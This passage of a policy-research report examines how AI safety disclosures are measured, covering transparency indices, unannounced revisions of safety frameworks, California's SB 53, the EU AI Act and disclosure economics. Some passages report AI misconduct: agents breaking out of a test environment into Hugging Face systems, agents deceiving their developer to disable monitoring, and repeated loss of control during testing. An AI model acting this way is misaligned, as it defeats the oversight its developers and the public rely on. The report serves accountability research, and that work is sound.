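These totals cannot show how much of the remaining fall comes from the new indicators. Harder questions could account for all of it, or more than all of it if companies had otherwise become more open. The best test would compare scores on the nine unchanged indicators. Wan and colleagues examined disclosures on those indicators and published examples, but did not report a separate average score for the nine.

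Some of the examples are real losses of information. AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data in 2024 but withheld it in 2025, and OpenAI stopped naming its computing provider. Others are less clear-cut. Mistral lost the point for open weights because its new flagship was a closed model, which is more a change of product than of candour.

Most companies that appear in both editions disclosed less of what the index asked for in 2025. The size of the drop is uncertain, but it was probably well below 17 points on average.

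### Promises and practice

Stelling and colleagues measured only what companies promise in their safety frameworks. They scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment, and governance (who makes decisions and who checks them). A firm commitment scores higher than a phrase such as "we may consider".

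Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. The standard is deliberately ambitious, and a framework that combined the best score any company earned on each criterion would get only 51%.

The scores cover only the text of each framework, so a company would score well for good promises it ignored and badly for a vague framework, even if its private procedures were careful. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this and publish the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores. They also disclose that SaferAI, where they work, helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. Readers can check G42's scores against the quotations, but it would have been better for outsiders to grade that framework.

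A score also goes out of date when the developer revises its framework. The 34% score is for version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and Anthropic published version 3 in February 2026. Anyone who adds these scores to the release table should record them by framework version rather than by company.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) also tries to assess what companies do in practice. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The index's summer edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The evidence includes model cards, research, benchmark results and a survey, which five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts graded each company in each domain.

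Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The experts could weigh the evidence as they saw fit, which let them consider important things that a checklist would miss. But the institute published only the averages, so readers can't calculate how much the experts agreed. A C could mean that all seven thought a company mediocre, or that some rated it highly and others poorly.

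Many of the indicators also have little to do with disclosure, such as those on watermarks for AI-generated content, whistleblower protection, and military use of AI. Another gives companies credit for answering the institute's own survey. The grades therefore can't substitute for the share of releases with a safety document.

Grades are easier to compare across editions here than in the Transparency Index, because 35 of the 37 indicators carried over from the winter edition. A change in indicators is therefore less likely to explain OpenAI's drop from C+ to C. It could still explain part of the drop, since both new indicators, on safety incidents and military use, were in the current harms domain.

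### Why the rankings disagree

Five developers appear in all three of these measures. The numbers in brackets are their ranks among the five.

| Developer | Transparency Index, 2025 (out of 100) | Framework score, Stelling and colleagues | AI Safety Index, summer 2026 (out of 4.3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 46 (1) | 34% (1) | 2.66 (1) |
| OpenAI | 35 (3) | 33% (2) | 2.28 (2) |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 41 (2) | 20% (4) | 2.01 (3) |
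| Meta | 31 (4) | 21% (3) | 1.32 (4) |
| xAI | 14 (5) | 16% (5) | 0.65 (5) |

Anthropic is first and xAI last every time, which is some evidence that the measures have something in common. The three in between change places. (Wan and colleagues give Anthropic 43 and Meta 28 in one passage, but only the figures in the table fit their published average.)

Much of the disagreement arises because the measures score different things. The Transparency Index rewards disclosure of any kind, so Google can earn points for explaining how it releases models and for publishing its usage rules. Stelling and colleagues look for firm commitments. They found that Google DeepMind's framework relied more on discretionary wording, while Meta's had more explicit commitments to threat modeling and to monitoring models after release. AI Lab Watch, which assesses a wider range of company practices, gave Google DeepMind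 20% and Meta 5%.

Which companies an assessment covers can matter even more than how it scores them. IBM has the highest score in the history of the Transparency Index, 95 out of 100, but it was not among the 12 companies assessed for the framework scores or the nine companies covered by the Future of Life Institute.

Weights can reverse a close result without any change in the evidence. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 23%, 27%, 20% and 15% in their four groups, and Google DeepMind 22%, 21%, 27% and 11%. With equal weights, Meta leads by 21.25 to 20.25. If the third group, treating risks, counted double, the totals would be

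Meta: (23 + 27 + 2 × 20 + 15) / 5 = 21.0

Google DeepMind: (22 + 21 + 2 × 27 + 11) / 5 = 21.6.

Google DeepMind would then be ahead. Both sets of weights are reasonable, so nobody should read much into a one-point gap.

The difference in timing adds some noise to the comparison. The Transparency Index assessed the companies' flagship models as of May 2025, while the Future of Life Institute's evidence extends more than a year beyond that. Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the institute's ranking between the winter and summer editions alone.

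### Changes that companies did not announce

When a company revises its safety framework, it usually publishes a changelog or a blog post about the new version, and researchers can check that account against the old and new texts. Zhu did this in *Silent Revision*, the September 2026 study that earlier sections used as an example of coding.

Zhu traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of consecutive versions. A commitment is any statement in which a company binds itself to a practice, from "must" down to "may". A change is material if it affects the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who has to act, how strong the obligation is, what the company will disclose, or what happens as a consequence.

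A material change counted as announced if someone who read only the company's account would learn which commitment had changed and in which direction. Suppose Tarn used to promise outside tests for every model and now promises them only for its largest. If Tarn writes "We now require outside tests only for our largest model", the change is announced. If it writes only "We have updated our testing rules", the change is partially announced, because Tarn has named the subject but not what changed. If Tarn doesn't mention testing, the change is silent.

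Eight of the 12 pairs had a published account. Their 392 material changes divide as follows.

| Status | Changes | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Announced | 140 | 36% |
| Partially announced | 134 | 34% |
| Silent | 118 | 30% |

The two rates given earlier come from this table. The lenient one, 30%, counts only the silent changes as unidentified, and the strict one adds the partially announced changes:

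(134 + 118) / 392 ≈ 64%.

Zhu left the other four pairs out of these rates because they all belong to xAI, which published no account of its revisions. That is sensible for judging the quality of accounts, but it means the rates omit the company that explained least. If xAI's 88 material changes were counted as unidentified, the rates would be 71% and 43%.

The results depend on the unit counted, as they do when counting releases. If one vague sentence covers a paragraph with three weakened commitments, it counts as three unidentified changes. When Zhu counted by document section instead, the rates fell to 49% and 20%.

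Google DeepMind had a threshold for AI that speeds up research "substantially", with a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The new version drops the example and compares the speed only with "historical rates", though the company's announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened". OpenAI's first framework committed it to continue enabling external research and government access. The second version kept only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and this change does not appear among the 12 items in the changelog.

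Across all 12 pairs, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened a commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document or a non-binding section. But the companies also added 173 new commitments, so the frameworks did not necessarily become weaker overall.

Companies were also less likely to point out the weakenings. Under the strict standard, 70% of weakenings went unidentified (130 of 187), compared with 52% of strengthenings (28 of 54). The difference appeared in seven of the eight pairs, all but Anthropic's first revision. A standard significance test gives p = 0.022, but it treats every change as independent. Dozens of changes share a single changelog, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests, and the consistency across pairs is more persuasive.

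The type of account made less difference. The rate was 61% for itemised changelogs and 70% for accounts in ordinary prose, but with only eight pairs, that gap could easily be due to chance. Accounts with more separate items tended to omit less, while longer accounts were hardly better than short ones.

A redline, which is a copy of the document with every edit marked, solves most of the problem. The one redline Zhu checked in full, for Anthropic's move from version 3.0 to 3.1, marked all five material changes, while the written accounts published with it omitted two. Readers still have to work out which edits matter. Anthropic published redlines for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest, from 2.2 to 3.0, where 58 of the 86 material changes went unidentified under the strict standard. Anyone with saved copies of both versions can make a redline in a few minutes with text-comparison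 software, which is another reason to save them.

The study's main weakness is that no human other than Zhu checked the Claude model's coding. A late review moved 84 changes from silent to partially announced. The review didn't affect the strict rate, which counts both, but it alone lowered the lenient rate by about 21 points.

Two other Claude models then coded a sample of 50 commitments. Their alphas against Zhu's codes for announced, partially announced and silent were only about 0.6, which by the usual convention is too low even for tentative conclusions. Most disagreements were between announced and partially announced, the distinction that the strict rate depends on. On the same sample, their strict rates were 52% and 55%, against 58% for Zhu. The 64% may therefore be a few points too high, and "more than half" is a safer summary. The coders agreed much more closely on which changes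 were fully silent.

An Anthropic model coded Anthropic's own revisions, which account for 165 of the 392 changes. Excluding them would raise the strict rate only slightly, to 66%, and the lenient rate to 35%. Either Anthropic described its changes somewhat better than other companies did, or the model coded them more favorably, and only human coders could determine which.

None of this shows that companies hid changes on purpose. The people who write changelogs may simply be prouder of what they added. Zhu also had no comparable figures for other industries, so it's unclear whether AI companies are worse at this than banks or airlines.

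## Checking announcements against legally required reports

Until recently, companies could revise their safety frameworks without explaining the changes. Since 1 January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has required the largest developers to publish any materially modified framework, with a justification, within 30 days. The law also requires documents about individual models. The EU and China also impose reporting duties, and New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to California's.

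If Tarn publishes no system card, it may have broken a law that required one, or it may only have declined to make a voluntary disclosure. To tell which, a researcher has to know who the law covers, what triggers a report, when the report is due, what it must contain and whether the public can see it.

### California's SB 53

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's copy of the enacted text, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. A model initially trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations would cross the threshold if its developer used another 3 × 10²⁵ to fine-tune it.

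A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, such a model. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A company's status can therefore change every January. If Tarn took in $450 million in 2025 and $600 million in 2026, it would become a large frontier developer in 2027 even if its models stayed the same.

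| Duty | Who owes it | When | Public? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | Yearly review; material changes within 30 days | Yes |
| Basic transparency report | All frontier developers | Before or at deployment | Yes |
| Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments in that report | Large frontier developers | Before or at deployment | Yes |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | No |
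| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery | No |
| Warning of imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | Within 24 hours of discovery | No duty to publish |

The basic transparency report contains very little about safety. It has to give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, languages, kinds of output and intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A smaller frontier developer could publish a compliant report that scores zero on the scale of safety statements described earlier.

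Large frontier developers must also summarize their risk assessments and the results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and other steps they took under their frameworks. That should usually put them at level 4, a result for the named model. But the assessments only have to cover catastrophic risk, which the law limits to incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with certain weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime unsupervised, or evading control. A report could comply with the law without mentioning bias, privacy or ordinary jailbreaks.

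Developers can put all of this information in a system card, so searching only for documents called "transparency report" could miss it. Developers can also redact information to protect trade secrets and security, but they have to describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. A column for redactions would be useful in the table of releases.

SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving a few selected customers access can therefore trigger a report, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. The law doesn't define "release date", so two companies could reasonably report different dates for the same kind of staged launch.

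### Checking summaries against the statute

Law firms' summaries are quicker to read, but they can mislead readers about which developers must disclose what. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) assigns the transparency report to all frontier developers in its opening list, but to large ones in its later discussion. Both are partly correct, because all frontier developers must publish the basic report but only large ones must provide the risk summaries.

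The same article lists internal whistleblower channels as a duty of all frontier developers, but the statute requires an anonymous channel only from large ones. The article also applies the 24-hour deadline in one place to incidents that involve death or serious injury, while the statute applies it to an imminent *risk* of either. The warning goes to the appropriate authority, such as the police.

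Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) avoids this problem by writing that the law applies to "certain developers", which is unlikely to be wrong but doesn't help determine which developers have which duties. News stories need checking too. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* says OpenAI opposed SB 53 in 2024, but legislators introduced that bill in January 2025. Engadget may have confused it with SB 1047, a broader bill that, according to the California State Assembly, the governor vetoed after the 2024 session.

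A large frontier developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers, so one that fails to publish a required report could be breaking the law without facing a fine. Compliance may well be lower among smaller developers, so it makes sense to report their compliance separately.

### Records that the public cannot see

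Incident reports and internal-use summaries go to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a confidential portal for submitting them. The reports and summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so a journalist can't obtain them with an ordinary records request.

From 2027 the office must produce an annual report with anonymised totals for the incidents it has reviewed. These totals will help count incidents, but nobody will be able to match them to particular models.

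Counts of reported critical safety incidents may be much lower than readers expect because the legal definition is narrow. Theft of a model's weights, or loss of control over a model, counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. The only category that requires no actual harm is a model deceiving its own developer to get around monitoring or controls. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show materially greater catastrophic risk.

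The totals could also drop for administrative reasons. The office may designate a federal law or guidance document with equivalent or stricter incident rules. Developers could then comply with that instead, even if the federal rules don't require any report to California.

### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

The AI Act covers providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based. It presumes that a model has systemic risk once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs in advance, so notice can be due months before a launch, and some notices may concern models that are never released.

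Besides publishing the training summary, all providers keep technical documentation, which the AI Office can request. Providers of models with systemic risk must test the models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and hacking, and report serious incidents. The Act doesn't require these providers to publish their safety test results.

The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance with these duties. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to give the AI Office a framework and, normally by the time a model reaches the market, a report on that model. They agree to publish summaries of these documents only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The AI Office could therefore have a detailed account of a model's hacking tests when the public has only the launch announcement.

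Signing the Code is optional, and Meta declined in July 2025. A company that hasn't signed can meet the Act's requirements in other ways, so its lack of a Code document is not a breach.

The European Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, but it does not appear to have done so as of November 2026. The list would be the best official check on a count of frontier models in Europe, although trade-secret protection could leave gaps. Until it comes out, researchers have to rely on uncertain estimates of training compute.

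Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding information, evaluating models, ordering restrictions or withdrawals, and imposing fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so a count of missing training summaries that includes them will overstate the number of breaches.

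Incident reporting is uncertain in the EU as well. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that the Act defines a serious incident in terms of AI systems, the finished products, rather than the models inside them. The paper describes an incident that would not have to be reported because it caused no physical damage. The Commission's guidelines are meant to close part of the gap by including serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model or its physical infrastructure. A researcher comparing EU and Californian incident totals would be comparing counts based on different definitions.

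### New York, Illinois and China

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) describes the differences between the act and California's SB 53 as minor but meaningful. One difference is that New York gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California gives them 15 days, so an incident near the end of December could fall in different years in the two states' records.

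Illinois followed in mid-2026 with SB 315. According to KPMG (2026), all three laws require developers to disclose how they assess and manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. Illinois adds its own requirements, so a report written for California may not satisfy Illinois law. The table of releases should therefore have a separate column for each state.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative-leaning American Enterprise Institute, compares the three laws and calls mandated transparency the right starting point for technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Agreement on this approach seems fairly broad. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks and mentions further bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. If more states pass such laws, anyone counting disclosures would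 probably find more copies of similar documents rather than more information about each model.

In China, by contrast, companies register services rather than models. The 2023 rules also require a security assessment of each service that has to register. The public lists include names, companies, registration numbers and dates. Companies that only develop models, or offer them only abroad, do not have to register anything under these rules.

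An older algorithm registry covers technologies such as recommendation feeds and synthetic media. One chatbot can appear in both that registry and the generative AI one. Apps that use another company's registered model go through a lighter procedure with local regulators, so one model used by ten apps could produce eleven generative AI entries.

The assessments themselves are not public. A 2024 technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, so companies that register their services have usually done some testing. The SemiAnalysis review found published safety results for only 3.6% of Chinese releases, but many developers with no published result may have given results to the regulator. Much of that testing concerns political content rather than dangerous capabilities.

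### What the records would reveal about one model

Suppose Tarn had revenue of $800 million in 2026 and trains Tarn-6 in 2027 with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Training passes 10²⁵ FLOP on 10 March. Selected customers start using the model on 1 September, and everyone else gets it on 1 October. On 20 November, Tarn registers a Chinese chatbot based on the model. The table assumes that all the laws are in force.

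| Regime | What the public would learn | What would stay confidential or unrecorded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California | Release date, intended uses, and summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, due by 1 September | Internal-use summaries and incident reports; no duty to disclose the exact training compute |
| EU | A summary of the training content; the model's name, if the Commission publishes its list | The notice, due by 24 March at the latest; technical documentation; the model report if Tarn signed the Code |
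| New York and Illinois | Information about Tarn's safety protocols and risk assessments | Details of individual incidents reported to the states |
| China | The chatbot's name, the company and the registration on 20 November | The security assessment; possibly which version of Tarn-6 is behind the chatbot |

A journalist working from launch posts would date Tarn-6 to 1 October. The other dates are correct too, but they record different events. Merging them into a single date field would hide the fact that outsiders used the model for a month before the public launch.

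The laws would also treat updates differently. Suppose Tarn improves Tarn-6 in December without changing its name. In the EU, the improved version would usually count as a later stage of the same model. In California, it would need a new transparency report if the model is "substantially modified". The statute doesn't define that phrase, but it requires each large frontier developer to explain in its framework how it decides when a modification is substantial.

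Two companies could therefore make identical updates and owe different numbers of reports. A researcher should read the rule in a company's framework before calling a missing report for an update a breach. Smaller frontier developers don't have to publish a framework, so their rules may be impossible to find.

### Matching a press count to the filings

Observers start with the list of releases and work out whether the law required a document for each one. Suppose Tarn's observers have found 60 releases in the press and want to check them against SB 53. They estimate each model's training compute, sort the releases into four groups, and then search the developers' sites for documents with all the required fields.

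| Group | Releases | Was a report due? | Reports found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New model, estimated at 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP or more | 11 | Almost certainly | 10 |
| Update to one of those models | 3 | Only if it was a substantial modification | 1 |
| Near the threshold, or no estimate | 10 | Unclear | 1 |
| Estimated well below the threshold | 36 | No | 5 |
| Total | 60 | | 17 |

Dividing the 17 reports by the 60 releases gives a "compliance rate" of 28%, which is badly wrong because most of the releases didn't need a report and five of the reports were voluntary. Among the clearest cases, the rate is 10 out of 11, or 91%.

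If every release in the first three groups needed a report, 12 of the 24 reports would be missing. If only the clearest cases needed one, one would be missing. The observers should publish both figures, because no one can tell from the public record which is closer to the truth. The first group starts at three times the legal threshold because even a good compute estimate can be off by a factor of three.

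The one missing report would be a reason to investigate, but it wouldn't prove a breach. The developer might have put it in a system card under another name, or trained the model with far less compute than outsiders thought. It's also unclear which developers SB 53 covers. Its definitions contain no geographical test, and a Chinese developer with no customers in California could argue that the law doesn't apply to it. The simplest next step is to ask the company and record its answer, with the date.

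The observers should also check the reports against their list of releases. If they find transparency reports for two models that aren't among the 60 releases, they should check whether selected customers have access to either model and add any releases they confirm. A report without a launch post doesn't prove that the model is in use, since a company can publish the report first.

Names are harder to match in China. The registry often names a service instead of a model, and the company listed may be a local subsidiary. A model should count as matched only if the registry entry or another document connects the service to it. Otherwise, the researcher can record only that the developer had a registered service by the date of the entry.

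### Compliance in 2026

No compliance rate for SB 53 had been published by November 2026. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others, is a guide to implementing the law and does not measure compliance. It describes basic choices that California still has to make, including which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort through incident information.

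The Carnegie report argues that SB 53's main value is the evidence it produces for later policy, with companies disclosing what they do and the state verifying it. It adds that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Its writers know the subject well but have close ties to the field. One has since joined the state office that receives the incident reports, and another has joined Anthropic.

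Around the start of EU enforcement, AI Accountability Lab published a piece that assessed 39 public training summaries and listed 20 as missing. The publication rate would be 66% (39 of 59), but only if both counts come from the same list of models that needed a summary. In late August, the AI Office wrote to more than 30 companies that had not published one. None of these figures cover safety testing, because the summaries describe training data.

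The best-known alleged breach of SB 53 concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI released in early February 2026. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) covers both sides. OpenAI had rated the model "high" risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards at that level against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so releasing the model without those safeguards would break the law.

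OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as requiring the safeguards only for a model that combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its intent in the model's system card.

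The critics' best argument is that, if the framework was ambiguous, OpenAI could have corrected it before the release instead of explaining its reading in a document that came out with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, did not find the wording ambiguous. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. That weakens its case but doesn't prove that the model had that autonomy.

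The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so the right entry in a table is "alleged, disputed, unresolved". Checking only whether the documents existed would have found nothing wrong, because OpenAI had published a framework and released the system card with the model. The dispute was over whether OpenAI had done what the framework required.

### The lawsuit against OpenAI

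California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, mainly over an attack in July in which its AI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The state claims the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI had tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

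IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state's claims are for public nuisance and violations of its Unfair Competition Law, so the lawsuit should not be recorded as the first enforcement action under SB 53. The state is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation, far below SB 53's maximum of $1 million. No court had ruled on the allegations when the article came out.

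In *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit seemed to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the Attorney General. The Attorney General's office complained that OpenAI had not answered detailed questions about other incidents. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can publish a lot about one incident and withhold information about others.

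The complaint also shows that an incident total means little without a definition of "incident". IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. Most of these cases may not have been critical safety incidents under SB 53, which counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury or falls into another category. Cases in which agents deceived OpenAI to disable its monitoring are more likely to qualify, if they also materially increased catastrophic risk. Depending on the definition, the count could therefore be more than 80, a handful or zero.

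OpenAI had asked in August for an amendment covering part of this gap. Engadget reports that the company wanted the law to require monitoring of models in training or evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) thought OpenAI might have made the request partly to hinder competitors. If California required this monitoring and made developers report what they found, incident totals would probably rise without any change in how the models behaved.

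### How a new law breaks a time series

A new law has the same effect on safety disclosures. Suppose the developers covered by the law release 20 models in the year before it takes effect and 20 in the year after, and run serious safety tests on 16 models each year. They publish results for eight models in the first year and 15 in the second.

The disclosure rate rises from 40% to 75%, but the share of models tested stays at 80%, so a headline saying that AI companies had nearly doubled their safety work would be wrong. SB 53 could realistically lead to this mistake because, as Brookings notes, much of the law codifies practices that major companies already claimed to follow. Some of the new documents will therefore describe work that predates the law.

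A comparison group helps to show how much of the rise is due to the law. Suppose that developers outside the law also release 20 models a year, and publish results for two before it and three after. Their rate rises from 10% to 15%. The estimated effect of the law on publication is then

(75 − 40) − (15 − 10) = 30 percentage points.

This assumes the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same number of points, which is doubtful here. The covered companies train larger models and receive more press attention. Some may also have published more in late 2025 to prepare for the law, which the governor signed on 29 September, and developers the law doesn't cover may copy the new documents. Either would make the law's effect look too small.

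SB 53 can also reduce disclosure. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. Lawyers may respond by deleting vague claims from launch posts. A keyword count would then show fewer safety statements, even though the remaining ones were more reliable. Companies must also now follow their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to make fewer firm commitments in them.

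Several dates need a mark on any chart that runs through this period.

| Date | Change | Possible effect on a count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 August 2025 | EU duties for new general-purpose models begin | More training summaries |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect | More reports with required fields, some of them in existing system cards |
| 2 August 2026 | EU enforcement begins | Late summaries for models already on the market |
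| 1 January 2027 | The RAISE Act takes effect, and California's annual incident reports begin | Incident totals appear where there were none |

More breaks in the count of required reports are likely. By 1 January 2027, and each year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a large frontier developer. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that too broad a definition would impose unnecessary rules on fairly harmless models. If legislators raised the compute threshold, the number of required reports could fall while the number of releases kept growing.

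California has also proposed new safety standards and continuing oversight of developers, according to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026). A federal law could expand or reduce required reporting. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a draft that closely follows the state laws' requirements but might also override them. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so some of the reports California requires could stop.

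Individual companies can also have breaks in their data. When a developer's revenue passes $500 million, it must start publishing risk summaries the following January. On a chart of all developers, this would look like a gradual improvement in openness, though it might only reflect revenue growth. Tracking a fixed group of companies and recording the year each duty began to apply to each company avoids most of the problem.

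The most useful series across the break may be one that counts details no law requires. SB 53 requires large developers to summarize their assessments and results, but not to disclose the number of trials, the exact instructions or the grading method. Publishing those details is still voluntary, as it was in 2025, so a rise in level 5 disclosures would be better evidence of greater openness than a rise in the number of reports.

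## How choices about what to announce distort the counts

Even under the new laws, Tarn decides most of what the public learns about its models. It can keep a model for its own staff, release one without a launch post, or write a launch post that leaves out the safety tests. Journalists then choose which of Tarn's announcements to cover. Announcement selection, the process by which some releases and safety facts become public and others do not, can bias a count even if every record in it is accurate.

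### Where records drop out

Suppose developers finish 500 models in a year, and a researcher searches news stories for released models with a safety statement. A model can drop out of the count at five stages. The probabilities here are invented.

| Stage | Probability | Models left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer releases the model instead of keeping it internal | 0.40 | 200 |
| It announces the release | 0.90 | 180 |
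| The announcement mentions safety | 0.50 | 90 |
| A journalist covers the launch and the safety statement | 0.60 | 54 |
| The researcher's collection includes the story | 0.80 | 43 |

The observed count is the true count times the product of the probabilities:

500 × 0.40 × 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.80 ≈ 43.

The starting point depends on the question. If the question is how many models came out, the true count is 200, and the formula should include neither the first probability nor the probability for safety statements.

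Each probability applies only to models that got through the earlier stages. Journalists might cover 60% of the announcements that mention safety but only 40% of the others, so using an average of the two would give the wrong answer. Multiplying the correct probabilities for each stage gives an exact result, even when the stages are closely related.

Some facts become public without passing through every stage. A reporter may learn about a model that its developer never announced, and a changelog may list a release that had no launch post. Anyone counting from such sources has to calculate a separate product for each route, add the results, and remove duplicates.

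The earlier stages are harder to check. Researchers can measure the last stage with the recall test described earlier, and estimate press coverage by comparing developers' announcements with news reports. Changelogs reveal some unannounced releases. But no public source lists the models that developers finished and kept private, so the first probability is mostly guesswork.

### Effects on growth and on shares

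Suppose developers launch 100 models in each of two years. The press covers 50% of the launches in the first year and 80% in the second, because readers have become more interested in AI. A count based on press coverage rises by 60%, from 50 to 80, although the number of launches hasn't changed.

If coverage had stayed at 50% in both years, the counts would have been half the true number but would have correctly shown no growth. The observed growth factor is the true growth factor times the ratio of new coverage to old, here 1 × 0.80/0.50 = 1.6. The same rise in coverage could hide a decline in launches. If they fell from 100 to 80, the count would still rise from 50 to 64.

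Shares calculated from announcements are biased when developers announce some groups of models more often than others. Suppose 40 of 100 launched models had safety tests. Developers announce tested models with probability 0.9, perhaps because these are usually their flagships, and untested models with probability 0.6.

| | Launches | Announced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tested | 40 | 36 |
| Untested | 60 | 36 |
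| Share tested | 40% | 50% |

Only the ratio of the two probabilities matters. If they were 0.45 and 0.30, the researcher would find 18 models of each kind and again report 50%. Multiplying the true odds of 40 to 60 by the ratio, 0.9/0.6 or 1.5, gives even odds. So a source that includes a third of all launches without favouring tested models can give a more accurate share than one that includes three-quarters.

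### Why companies might reveal everything

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently gave a reason to expect little selection of this kind. Suppose 100 companies have each tested a model. Their safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and customers pay more for a model they expect to be safer. A company can publish its score for free or say nothing, but it can't lie.

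If nobody published, customers would assume that every model scored 50. Companies with higher scores would gain by publishing. The remaining companies would average 25, so those above 25 would publish too, and so on until only the company with the worst score had no reason to publish. Economists call this unravelling. If this happened in the AI industry, customers would learn almost as much from a missing safety result as from a published one.

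Robert Verrecchia explained in 1983 that unravelling might stop early because disclosure can be costly, for instance when it helps competitors. Richardson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, summarises the result that a higher fixed cost of disclosure means a higher threshold for disclosing.

In the example, suppose that publishing hurts a company as much as losing 10 points. A company that scores exactly at the threshold *T* does equally well by publishing, which is worth *T* − 10, or staying silent, which is worth the average score below *T*, or *T*/2. Setting these equal gives *T* = 20, so companies that score below 20 stay silent.

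*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) examined why managers withhold information even when releasing it would affect only the share price and not future earnings. Dye argued that outsiders may not know whether a silent company has anything to disclose, so a company with bad results can pass for a company with no results.

Suppose only half of the 100 companies have tested their models, and nobody can tell which half. The threshold is now about 41. The silent group contains the 50 untested companies, whose models would score 50 on average, and about 21 tested companies that average about 21. Customers therefore expect a silent company's model to score

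(50 × 50 + 21 × 21) / 71 ≈ 41,

and a company with a lower score does better by keeping quiet.

| Assumption | Tested companies that stay silent |
| --- | --- |
| Disclosure is free and everyone knows that all companies tested | Only the one with the worst score |
| Disclosure costs 10 points | Those below 20 |
| Disclosure costs 20 points | Those below 40 |
| Half of the companies tested | Those below about 41 |
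| 90% of the companies tested | Those below about 24 |

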